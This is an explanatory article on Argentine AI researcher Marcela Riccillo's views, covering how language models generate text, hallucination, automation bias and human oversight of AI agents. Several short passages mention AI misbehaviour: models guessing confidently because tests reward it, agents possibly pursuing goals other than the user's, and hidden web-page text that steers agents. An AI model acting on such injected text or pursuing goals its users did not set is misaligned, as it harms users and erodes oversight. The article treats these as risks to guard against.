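# Marcela Riccillo on ChatGPT and generative AI in the Argentine media

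## Who Marcela Riccillo is and how ChatGPT produces an answer

Marcela Riccillo is an Argentine computer scientist who works on and teaches artificial intelligence and robotics. She holds a doctorate in computer science from the University of Buenos Aires (UBA). She has explained her subjects to people outside the field since at least 2012, and her audiences have included schoolchildren, radio listeners, university students and people at locally organised TEDx events. Her field became a subject of everyday conversation after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The Chilean magazine Mensaje reported in *Chatgpt* (2023) that the chatbot had more than a hundred million registered users after two months.

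### Career and public work

Natalí Schejtman interviewed Riccillo as a researcher in humanoid robotics for the opening piece of *Robótica* (2012), a magazine that the Argentine state company Educ.ar produced for pupils in the government's school netbook programme. Humanoid robotics is the branch of robotics that builds robots with a human shape and studies how people react to them.

Riccillo spoke about AI and robotics in medicine at the first CACIDI, an Argentine computing congress held at UBA. La Nación, a Buenos Aires daily, reported that she was then working at IBM with Watson, a system that supported medical diagnosis by drawing on a large database of published research. She also wrote an article, *¿Robots con Conciencia Artificial?* ("Robots with Artificial Consciousness?"), for the magazine of the computing faculty at the National University of La Plata. According to its author's note,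 she taught data science at UBA and researched AI at the Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires. Neither text is dated, so the order of these jobs is unclear. Both describe the field before ChatGPT; in her article, for instance, self-driving cars are not yet on sale.

She also teaches at the Buenos Aires Institute of Technology (ITBA), a private university, in its master's degree in data science and in a shorter professional course. The undated brochure for that course, the *Certificación Profesional en Inteligencia Artificial*, has a biography that credits her with more than fifteen years of information technology and AI projects in companies and institutions, without naming IBM or any other employer. It also lists most of her work for the general public: talks at TEDxRosario and TEDxBarcelona, articles in popular science magazines such as *Muy Interesante*, a robotics column on Radio Palermo,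 and a place on the jury of *Eureka*, a science programme on the public television channel Encuentro. The biography gives no dates for this work, but describes the radio column and jury work in the past tense.

No media appearance by Riccillo since November 2022 turned up in searches pairing her name with ChatGPT, with deepfakes (AI-made fake video or audio of real people) or with the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Her known remarks on AI are about earlier systems, not ChatGPT.

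### What she teaches

The ITBA course is for professionals and students who may never have programmed. They meet in person, do exercises in R, a programming language common in data science, and must pass three practical assignments. Most of the syllabus covers machine learning, which means building a system that extracts patterns from examples, instead of writing every rule by hand.

A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay could write the rules itself, such as refusing anyone below a certain income. With machine learning, it would instead collect several thousand past loans, label each one as repaid or unpaid, and run an algorithm that derives the rules from those records.

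A decision tree is the easiest kind of result to read. The algorithm tries out yes-or-no questions about the records, such as whether income is above a given figure or whether the person has missed a payment before, and keeps the question that best separates the repaid loans from the unpaid ones. It repeats the search within each resulting group until the groups are nearly uniform or too small to split. A new applicant's answers lead to one final group, and the forecast is the most common outcome in that group. The syllabus also includes support vector machines, which treat every loan as a point in space and look for the boundary with the widest gap on either side. A mathematical function called the kernel allows the boundary to curve.

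Neural networks are harder to interpret and matter more here, because ChatGPT runs on one. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The network makes a forecast for one loan or a small batch, and the training program measures the error. The program then calculates which direction to move each weight to shrink the error, and moves them all slightly that way. After many thousands of rounds, the forecasts fit the examples. They may not fit other borrowers, so the course also covers measures of performance. The usual check is to keep some records out of training and count the errors on those.

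Clustering, another topic on the list, needs no labels. The method in the syllabus is k-means, where k is the number of groups the user wants. The algorithm places k centres among the data, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Riccillo's students also apply it to pictures. Each pixel is a point with three coordinates, its amounts of red, green and blue, so grouping pixels by colour divides a photograph into regions such as sky, grass and road.

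The outline ends with an introduction to natural language processing and to preparing text for analysis. It does not mention ChatGPT or generative AI, though the opening module covers examples of current applications. Even so, someone who has followed the part on neural networks knows most of what they need to understand how a chatbot produces text.

### From sorting to writing

Generative AI refers to systems that produce new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in training. The bank's model isn't generative, because it only assigns each loan to one of two classes. ChatGPT answers a question with paragraphs that may never have existed before, which looks like a completely different activity.

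ChatGPT writes answers using a language model, a system trained to predict the next piece of text. A piece, or token, is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Predicting it is a sorting task like the bank's, but with something like a hundred thousand classes, one for every piece in the model's vocabulary. To write an answer, the model picks a piece, adds it to the end of the text, and makes a new prediction from the lengthened text. It repeats these steps until it picks a special piece that marks the end of the answer.

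Leandro Di Persia, who directs the AI degree at the engineering and water sciences faculty (FICH) of Argentina's Universidad Nacional del Litoral, explained the principle in FICH's *correr el límite de lo posible*. Training on enormous quantities of text, he said, teaches the model to predict a word in a given context, much as a phone's text predictor does, but "millions of times better". The comparison describes the prediction loop well but understates the amount of context, since a phone uses the last few words and a current language model uses many pages.

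The training examples need almost no labeling, because any existing text already contains the right answers. The training program gives the model the beginning of a passage and compares its prediction with the piece that comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that piece. It is about 0.5 for a probability of 0.6, about 1.2 for 0.3, and about 4.6 for 0.01. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, as in the loan example, and repeats this over a large share of the text that people have put online.

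The penalty measures how closely the model's predictions match the text. Training therefore steers the model towards true statements only to the extent that people write more true things than false ones on a subject. A web page that places the Australian government in Sydney adjusts the weights to make "Sydney" a more likely answer, just as a correct page does for "Canberra".

At launch, ChatGPT did not look anything up when it answered a question. It used only the question and its weights, which text from the web had shaped during training. Mensaje wrote that the application composes its answers from information on the web, and many readers probably pictured a kind of search engine.

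### A worked example

Suppose someone types "The capital of Australia is" and the model must supply the next word. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration, and each word counts as one piece for simplicity.

The network first produces a score for every candidate: 1.79 for Canberra, 1.10 for Sydney, and 0 for all other words, lumped together here as if they were one. To turn scores into probabilities, the program raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The three results are 6, 3 and 1, the total is 10, and the probabilities come out as:

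- Canberra: 0.6
- Sydney: 0.3
- other words: 0.1

The program then picks the next word by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.6, it writes Canberra; from 0.6 to 0.9, it writes Sydney; and above 0.9, it writes something else. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

If a thousand people ask, about 600 are told that the capital is Canberra and about 300 that it is Sydney. Of the remaining 100, some get another wrong city, such as Melbourne, and others get an opening like "located", which may still lead to the right answer. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the answers are therefore false. Someone who asks in five separate conversations has an 83 per cent chance of getting Sydney as the answer at least once (1 minus 0.7 to the fifth power).

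The "Sydney" answer is a hallucination, which is a fluent, plausible statement by a generative system that is false or, like a reference to a book nobody wrote, has no source. The program carried out the same steps for the 300 wrong answers as for the 600 right ones, so the word is misleading when it suggests a malfunction. Nothing in those steps marks an answer as right or wrong, and the two sentences are equally good English.

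The loop can then make the mistake harder to notice. Once "Sydney" is in the text, the model predicts what usually follows a mention of Sydney, so the sentence may go on to accurately describe Sydney as a harbour city of some five million people.

One might ask why the program draws lots at all when it could always take the most probable word. It can do that, and in this example every user would then read Canberra. Developers often keep some randomness because text written without any tends to be flat and repetitive. They control the amount with a setting, the temperature, by which the program divides all the scores before it converts them into probabilities. With the scores above, the results (rounded) are:

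| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

A low temperature helps only when the right word already has the highest probability. If the two cities were swapped, so that Sydney had 0.6 and Canberra 0.3, a program that always picks the most probable word would give the wrong capital to all thousand people. Sampling would give the right one to about 300. In this example, a hallucination can come from an unlucky draw or a wrong ranking, and removing the randomness prevents only the first.

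The invented figures are much too pessimistic for this question. Many texts name Canberra as the capital, and a current model puts nearly all of its probability there. A spread like 0.6 to 0.3 is more likely with facts that few people have written about, such as the year a provincial museum opened. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If an answer contains twenty factual details and the model gets each one right with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67 per cent. About a third of such answers would therefore contain at least one false detail.

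Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI trained the model further. People compared and rated its answers, and the program adjusted the weights to make highly rated answers more probable. This training turned a system that continues texts into one that answers questions. Later versions can also search the web. The program then gives the model passages from the pages it finds, along with the user's question. A passage that names Canberra raises the probability of Canberra, perhaps from 0.6 to 0.99. The model still predicts its reply one piece at a time, so the answer now depends on the quality of the pages as well as on the weights.

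## How Riccillo explains what AI systems can and cannot do

Riccillo's known remarks on what AI systems can and cannot do all predate ChatGPT, and her views may have changed since then. She still works in the field. ITBA's *Syllabus 2026 IA Aplicada Proyectos con ML* (2026) lists her as the teacher of a second course, on applied machine learning projects. Her known remarks are specific enough to compare with the systems that came later.

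They come from three texts. The interview in the school magazine *Robótica* dates from 2012. Her essay on artificial consciousness is undated, but the contents page of UNLP's *Revista Institucional de la Facultad de Informática* (2016), the La Plata computing faculty's magazine, lists it in the June 2016 issue. La Nación's undated report on the CACIDI congress is probably from late 2016 or early 2017, because it mentions the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology survey that went online in 2016 and asks what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid an accident.

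### The desk and the dumbbell

La Nación reported that Riccillo used desks to explain machine learning at the congress. She gives a machine examples of desks instead of programming it with a description of one. When she later shows it another desk, the machine can recognise it.

It is hard to describe a desk precisely. "A flat top on four legs, with a drawer" fits many kitchen tables and excludes a glass desk on trestles. When a machine learns from examples, nobody has to find the right definition. Riccillo's short explanation doesn't mention that the machine also needs pictures of things that aren't desks. If every training picture showed a desk, a program that answered "desk" to everything would make no errors in training and would be useless afterwards.

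Her other example was a failure. When asked for pictures of dumbbells, Google's image software treated the holder's arm as part of the object. She was probably referring to an experiment that Google engineers described in June 2015. They made pictures with a neural network trained to recognise objects. Starting from random noise, they calculated how to change each pixel to raise the network's score for "dumbbell", changed all the pixels slightly, and repeated the process. This reverses training, which adjusts the network's weights and leaves the pictures fixed. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

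This happens because each label applies to a whole photograph, and nothing in the training data marks which pixels are the dumbbell and which are the person. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of the photos labelled "dumbbell" show an arm, against 30 per cent of all other photos. Seeing an arm in a new photo then triples the odds that it shows a dumbbell (0.9 divided by 0.3), and seeing no arm cuts the odds to a seventh (0.1 divided by 0.7). Using the arm as evidence improves predictions as long as new photos resemble the training photos, but makes them worse in a sports shop, where the dumbbells lie on racks.

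Selecting the photos differently would help. If arms appeared in 30 per cent of the photos in both groups, the ratio would be 1 and an arm would not affect the program's answer. More photos from the same gyms would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Testing the program on held-back photos would probably miss the problem, since they come from the same collection.

### From recognising objects to writing text

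The desk example explains how a system learns, but only part of what a chatbot does. An object recogniser takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, and anyone looking at the desk can see whether the label is right. A language model makes hundreds of choices in a row, each depending on the ones before it, and many different answers may be acceptable. Users also have less to check the answer against, because they often ask about things they do not know.

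The lesson of the dumbbell still applies to language models, which also learn what usually appears together. If most biographies of scientists in its training text mention a doctorate, a model may add one to the biography of a scientist who never finished a degree. Image generators are even closer to the Google experiment. Many start from noise and turn it into a picture step by step, using a network trained to remove noise from existing images.

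Two other explanations in the Argentine press deal directly with language models. The journalist Martina Rúa explained in La Nación in April 2023 that these models predict the next word, and in the Córdoba newspaper La Voz, Diego Maniloff described them as impostors. Rúa's explanation is the most useful of the three for understanding how a model produces an answer, which the desk example cannot show. Maniloff's image is a good warning that fluent writing doesn't prove knowledge, but an impostor intends to deceive, and Riccillo holds that machines have no intentions. Her examples better explain where a system's patterns come from and why a whole class of answers can be wrong in the same way.

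### Intelligence and programming

In the interview for *Robótica*, Riccillo defined intelligence as reacting to the environment, a definition she chose from among many. A crane that lifts things as someone moves the controls has no intelligence, she said, although people used to call such machines robots. A robot that avoids bumping into the table, learns where things are, or answers when a person speaks to it has some. ChatGPT meets this modest standard by replying to what people write. The standard does not require understanding, so calling a system intelligent in this sense leaves open whether it thinks.

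She also described the technology's limits in 2012. Some androids, robots with synthetic skin and a realistic human appearance, could converse, but poorly. Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, compared talking with them to talking with a five-year-old. Riccillo thought androids' appearance was well ahead of their intelligence. Language models have since become fluent on almost any subject, though most people use them through a screen, with no robot body. She reported a hope in Korea and Japan that robots would be helping people at home in their daily lives by 2020. This proved too optimistic, as the vacuum cleaner was still the only robot that many households owned that year.

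In her essay, Riccillo writes that humanoid robots behave entirely as they are programmed to. She puts "see", "process speech" and "learn" in quotation marks when she applies them to machines. She gives the example of a robot facing a wall, whose sensors detect the wall and which turns because a person programmed it to.

This illustration fits a simple mobile robot, but it conflicts with the desk example, which is meant to show that nobody writes the rule. Engineers choose the network's design, the training examples and the measure of error. The training program then sets the weights. A large language model has billions of them, and no engineer can tell from them what the model will answer. "Programmed by people" therefore accurately describes how developers build a chatbot, but it is misleading about the chatbot's individual answers. Developers discover many of the system's abilities and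 faults only by testing it.

### Common sense

Riccillo thought robots could hardly attain common sense, which today belongs to people. She does not define the term in her essay, but she explains that machines can help with decisions, while people bring their feelings, experiences and emotions to each one. Common sense could mean everyday knowledge of how objects and people behave, or judgement that depends on lived experience.

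If she meant everyday knowledge, written language has turned out to be much easier for machines than she expected. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," a reader knows that "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase, although the grammar is the same. Researchers long used such pairs to test common sense, because working out what "it" refers to requires knowing something about objects and containers. Current language models handle these pairs easily.

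Robots are a harder test because a machine with a body has to use information to act. If a language model controlled a simulated humanoid and completed 60 of 100 household tasks, that would be remarkable for a system that mainly handles text. But 40 failures would be far too many for a robot that lifts an elderly person out of bed, one of the uses Riccillo imagined in 2012.

Such a score would not measure common sense directly, because the model could fail a task by controlling the body poorly as easily as by misunderstanding the situation. Success in simulation would also not show how well the same model would handle worn motors, slippery floors or a child who runs in front of the robot.

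If she meant judgement rooted in experience, neither kind of test can settle the matter. A model can use thousands of written accounts to describe the grief of losing a parent without having lost anyone. One can test whether its advice is worse for that reason by comparing it with a person's, case by case. Whether the model lacks something even when its advice is equally good is a question about consciousness.

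### Jobs

Riccillo's known view on employment is also from 2012 and concerns robots. She contrasted a Western theory, in which people see robots as tools and fear losing their work to them, with an Eastern one, in which people see robots as companions. Her example of the Eastern view was Astro Boy, the good and strong robot child of Japanese comics. She said people had also feared that computers would take their jobs, and that computers had replaced some jobs but opened up many new fields of work and study. She believed the same would happen with robots.

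Riccillo's argument is reasonable about the past. She concedes that some people lose but says little about who they are. A typist whose job disappears does not necessarily become a programmer, so total employment can grow while particular workers end up worse off. The comparison also depends on new work going to people. Computers created jobs partly because they could do only what someone had programmed in detail, which took many programmers. A system that learns from examples may learn the new tasks too. Generative AI also affects work that the industrial arms and household helpers she discusses did not, such as translating, illustrating and writing code.

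Creativity is the one question people now ask about generative AI that Riccillo did not address. She came closest in her essay, when she mentioned a robot in England that works as an actor and welcomes museum visitors. She gave it as an example of humanoids "working" among people (the quotation marks are again hers) and did not discuss whether its performance was art.

### Feelings and consciousness

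Riccillo opens the essay by stating flatly that today's robots have no consciousness, emotions or feelings. They are machines, even if they have striking eyes and walk on legs, and they have no desires or intentions. She argues that people who "humanise" robots project their own feelings onto them. Some laboratories are studying whether they could give a robot an artificial consciousness, but nobody knows if it will ever exist, because nobody yet knows for certain how biological consciousness works.

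Her point about projection still holds. The German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn made a related point on a visit to Buenos Aires, according to Perfil's *Catrin Misselhorn* (2026). She considers our empathy with robots an illusion, though not a deception. Chatbots can prompt this empathy even without a face. The human writing used to train a model contains countless sentences in which people say they are sad or afraid, so the model can produce such sentences whether or not it feels anything. Riccillo drew the same distinction in 2012, when she said that robots express feelings but do not have them.

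Projection, however, only explains why people would see feelings in a machine that had none. It does not show that the machine has none, since people also project onto dogs, which do have feelings. Her remark about biological consciousness also weakens her argument, because if nobody knows what produces consciousness, it is hard to be certain that a given system lacks it. This uncertainty matters more for systems that discuss their own states at length than for the robot vacuum cleaners and museum guides of 2016, which gave people little reason to suspect an inner life.

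One of her tests also no longer works. In 2012 she said that a robot could not refuse a task because it did not feel like doing it. Chatbots now refuse requests every day. Developers reward certain kinds of refusal in training, which explains the behaviour, so a refusal is not evidence of a wish. But an observer can no longer tell from behaviour alone whether a system is refusing because it does not feel like doing the task.

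AI developers disagree about whether their systems have moral status, meaning whether the systems' interests count for their own sake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it is highly uncertain whether its models do. In August 2025, partly as a precaution, it let some of them end conversations with persistently abusive users. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Riccillo's statement about the robots of 2016 is close to Suleyman's position, but her reason for opposing conscious robots is closer to Anthropic's concern. She said in the *Robótica* interview that such a robot would suffer, for instance when its owner replaced it with a newer one.

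She was more confident then that it could happen, saying that when researchers set themselves a goal, they will most likely reach it. By 2016 her answer was "nobody knows", which is more defensible and still true.

### Complete AI

Riccillo separates existing AI from what she calls complete AI ("inteligencia artificial completa"), but her two accounts of complete AI differ. In La Nación's report, it is a system that could become so complex that it might develop a kind of consciousness and think in terms of its own interests. She considered this a distant problem. In the essay, she uses "complete AI" and "super artificial intelligence" as other names for artificial consciousness.

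The difference matters because the report's version makes a claim that could be false. A system might become extremely complex and capable without becoming conscious, and it would then not be complete AI under the essay's definition. Distinguishing ability from consciousness has become more important since 2016, because language models have gained a wide range of abilities that anyone can measure with tests, but there is still no accepted test for consciousness.

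An AI system could also act on its own interests without being conscious. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, already pursue goals by browsing, buying or sending email. Usually a user has given them the goal. If training left an agent with a tendency to pursue something else, the consequences for other people would be the same whether or not it felt anything.

People learn moral principles as they grow up and gather experience. In the essay, Riccillo wonders whether researchers could give a conscious robot the principles it would need to live among humans. Developers already face a version of this question. They use written principles and human ratings to train chatbots to refuse some requests and handle others carefully, but the chatbots sometimes break those principles in situations the training did not cover.

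## Errors, misplaced trust and her advice to the public

Riccillo's known remarks all predate ChatGPT, so they include no advice on chatbots' false answers and invented sources, users' privacy, the use of chatbots in schools or emotional reliance on them. She is not known to have spoken about deepfakes either. Her point that people project their feelings onto robots is relevant to emotional reliance, but she gave no advice with it. The privacy warnings in La Nación's report on the CACIDI congress came from another speaker, the cryptographer Hugo Scolnik. Riccillo did, however, give a short and definite answer about errors and trust at the congress.

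### The nearest risk

An audience member asked her what risks AI development brings. She answered that the real and nearest risk is that people may think a claim must be true because an AI system made it, and that they will have to learn not to trust such systems blindly. She recommended that a human always have the last word and that every university degree covering AI also teach AI ethics.

This kind of harm occurs only when a system makes an error and a user believes it. Riccillo recommends adding a person who checks the answer and can reject it.

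At the congress, Riccillo said that people should have the last word because a person programmed the machine. That is a good reason not to treat it as an oracle, but it doesn't show that the person checking will do any better, since people make mistakes too. In her essay, she argues instead that machines may suggest but the person must decide, because people bring feelings and experience to decisions. That argument is about what to do, whereas at the congress she was talking about whether a claim is true. Feelings and experience matter a great deal when a frail patient is considering an exhausting treatment, but much less when the question is whether the patient has a tumour.

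Her warning also assumes that users know they are dealing with an AI system. Martínez, in *El mayor problema con la inteligencia artificial*, reported that the AI specialist Juan Pablo Da Rocha thinks the biggest problem is telling what is real, because so much synthetic content circulates. Someone fooled by a fake video of a minister believes it because they seem to see the minister, not because they trust an AI system. Distrusting AI systems does not help that viewer, who needs to find out who first published the video and whether anyone reliable has confirmed it.

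### Why the system errs

Language models can be wrong because they predict likely text, but that doesn't explain why they so often answer when they could write "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes this habit to the way developers train and test the models.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that some errors would occur even if every training text were correct. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from texts that mention it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The model could still avoid false statements by declining to answer, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore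 gives a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. A model that is only 10 per cent sure expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence p then expects p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and the expected scores are:

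| Confidence | Wrong answer costs 0 | Wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.60 |

A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, as in the earlier example, should answer under the usual scoring and abstain under the proposed one.

In results that OpenAI published alongside the paper, its older model o4-mini answered almost every question on a test of hard factual questions, getting 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52 per cent and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. A ranking by right answers alone puts the older model first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3, the older model would score −201 per hundred questions and the newer one −56.

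The proposal changes the reward for guessing but adds no information to the model. It also depends on the model's confidence being accurate, because a model with 95 per cent confidence in a false statement will still give it as an answer. No single threshold suits everybody, since a guess at 60 per cent confidence is welcome in a pub quiz but dangerous for the dose of a medicine.

How often assistants err depends heavily on what people ask them. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in mid-2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and a major accuracy problem, such as an invented detail or outdated information, in 20 per cent. Models have improved since then,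 and news is a difficult subject because the facts keep changing, but one answer in five is still far too many for anyone who planned to repeat what they read.

### Why people believe it

At the congress, Riccillo described something close to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Laziness is not the only cause. If a system gets 2 answers in 100 wrong, someone who conscientiously checks 30 of them has a 55 per cent chance of finding no error (0.98 to the thirtieth power), and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. A more accurate system gives users even less reason to keep checking. People also rely on hesitation as a sign that someone may be unsure, but a chatbot's false sentences can read as smoothly as its true ones.

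Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, into two equal groups. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received only sound recommendations, while the researchers planted errors in the other group's recommendations for three of the cases.

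The doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three would have averaged about 28 points. The experiment shows that trained professionals follow bad advice often enough to do noticeably worse, but it had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better working alone.

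Experience offers only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, both the least and the most experienced radiologists chose the right category in about 80 per cent of cases. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in about 20 per cent of cases and the most experienced in about 46 per cent.

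These results complicate Riccillo's second recommendation. The Pakistani doctors had already studied how to use AI, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the training helped. A course in ethics might help less than one in which students practise on answers with planted errors, because students can know who is responsible for a mistake without being able to spot it.

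Her recommendation also reaches few of the people at risk, because it covers students whose degrees include AI, and most chatbot users never take one. El Cronista (2023), a Buenos Aires business newspaper, cited a survey by an Argentine institute in which nine out of ten students used ChatGPT for their assignments.

Riccillo's current courses don't list ethics as a topic. ITBA's outline for the general course includes "principles and good practices of modelling" and debates about applications, which may touch on it. ITBA's *Certificación Profesional en Inteligencia Artificial Aplicada* (2026) lists sound, images, text and simple interfaces as the topics of the applied course. This doesn't contradict her recommendation, which was about degrees, because both courses are professional certificates. The same brochure describes AI as a way to build tools that assist people and do not replace them,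 which agrees with what she said at the congress, although the text is unsigned.

### What a check requires

The specialists El Cronista interviewed about hallucinations gave more practical advice than Riccillo did, telling users what to check and where. Mariano Maisterrena, who lectures on AI, told users to verify what a chatbot writes, especially exact dates, bibliographies and names. Alexander Ditzend, the president of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence, said that ChatGPT had not replaced search engines, because everything in a search engine has a source and an institution responsible for it. Only Riccillo's advice settled who decides when the machine and the person disagree.

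Ditzend's contrast has become less sharp since 2023. Chatbots now search the web and link to pages, and search engines show AI-written answers above their results. A link is useful only if the user opens it and the page supports the claim. In the broadcasters' study, 31 per cent of the answers had serious problems with their sources, such as missing or misleading attributions.

A check must also be independent of the system that produced the answer. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had checked whether a case was real by asking ChatGPT itself, which replied that it was. Looking up each decision in a court database would have exposed the false citations within minutes. In *La IA no es infalible*, an article on the website of the Buenos Aires bar association, Langholz warns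 lawyers that AI, unlike a colleague or an assistant, does not understand what it produces.

Other errors are harder to find. Ditzend noted that sometimes only a specialist can detect a hallucination, so a person who has the final say but lacks that knowledge may have nothing to add. People can also lose such knowledge. The technology journalist Irina Sternik, who wants humans always to supervise AI, warned in Política Argentina's *Irina Sternik* (2026) that people will lose the ability to write if they delegate their writing.

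Some evidence for this worry comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors at these centres found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those done without AI afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. But if even half of the drop is a loss of skill, supervising AI gradually weakens the skill that supervision requires.

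### When the system does better than the checker

So far, people have been the safeguard against the machine's errors. Microsoft AI (2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, reported results that challenge this arrangement. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

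Suppose a physician reviews the system's answers to 100 of the very hard cases, and 83 are right and 17 wrong. Correcting half of the errors gains 8.5 cases, but also replacing one in ten of the right answers with a wrong one loses 8.3, so the review achieves almost nothing. A physician who is slightly more sceptical of the right answers makes the result worse, and one who always preferred their own diagnosis would reduce the number of right answers to about 36. Giving a person the final decision improves accuracy only if they can tell the system's errors from its correct answers.

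One good reply is that simulated cases leave out much of what makes practice difficult. In a simulation, the answers come from a prepared case, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or hide how much they drink. Hospitals also see cases unlike anything in the training data, such as a new infection or a faulty batch of test kits. A system can then go wrong as Google's software did with the dumbbells, by relying on a pattern that no longer holds. A doctor who knows what is happening in the ward may notice the error.

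The other reply is that a doctor can be held accountable. Unlike a computer program, a doctor can explain a decision to the family, answer to a court and lose a licence. This is a strong reason to have a responsible person, but not a reason for that person to overrule the system often, since a doctor could be just as accountable for ignoring good advice. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) also warns that when an automated system fails, an organisation may blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. A doctor with three minutes per case and no independent information would be in that position.

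Riccillo's two arguments support her rule to different degrees. For questions of fact, "always" is too strong. Where careful measurements in real clinics show that a system beats its reviewers, a hospital should need good evidence before letting a reviewer reject the system's answer. Her rule is much easier to defend for decisions. Whether to accept a painful treatment for a small chance of a longer life depends on what the patient values, and better diagnosis does not change who should make that choice. The legal specialist Alberto Biglieri took a narrower position than Riccillo's in an interview with Agretti (2026), *Hay decisiones que no pueden quedar en manos de la IA*. He encouraged people to use the new tools but said that some decisions cannot be left to AI, which allows that others can be.

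### When the system acts

At the congress Riccillo also talked about the Da Vinci surgical arms, which two hospitals in and around Buenos Aires were using for keyhole surgery. A surgeon controls the arms during the operation, so they don't act before the surgeon does. By contrast, OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI had opened Dots to subscribers who pay 20 dollars a month. A false sentence in a chat does harm only if somebody believes it, but a mistaken email from an agent reaches its recipient before the user can check it.

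Automation bias is a problem for the obvious way to apply her rule, which is to have the user approve every action. An agent that takes 40 actions a day and gets 99 per cent of them right makes a mistake about every two and a half days. The user would approve roughly a hundred actions for each one worth stopping, and would probably soon approve them without reading them.

It makes more sense for an agent to ask for approval according to how much harm a mistake would do. The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues can be reversed to set the threshold. If a wrong action does c times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should act only when its confidence exceeds c/(1+c). If buying the wrong printer paper causes three times the trouble that buying the right paper saves, the agent should go ahead only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. If an email to the wrong client would do 99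 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 99 per cent. Few users could state these harms and benefits precisely, and an agent's confidence may be wrong, so a spending limit and a list of actions that always need approval are safer than the formula alone.

The user also needs to see accurate details before approving. If an agent misreads a page and reports that it found "the cheapest refundable ticket", its summary repeats the mistake. Hidden text on a web page, written to steer any agent that reads it, can also cause such a mistake. For a purchase, the approval screen should therefore show the seller, total price and refund conditions directly from the shop's checkout page. For an email, it should show the actual recipients, the full text and any attachments.
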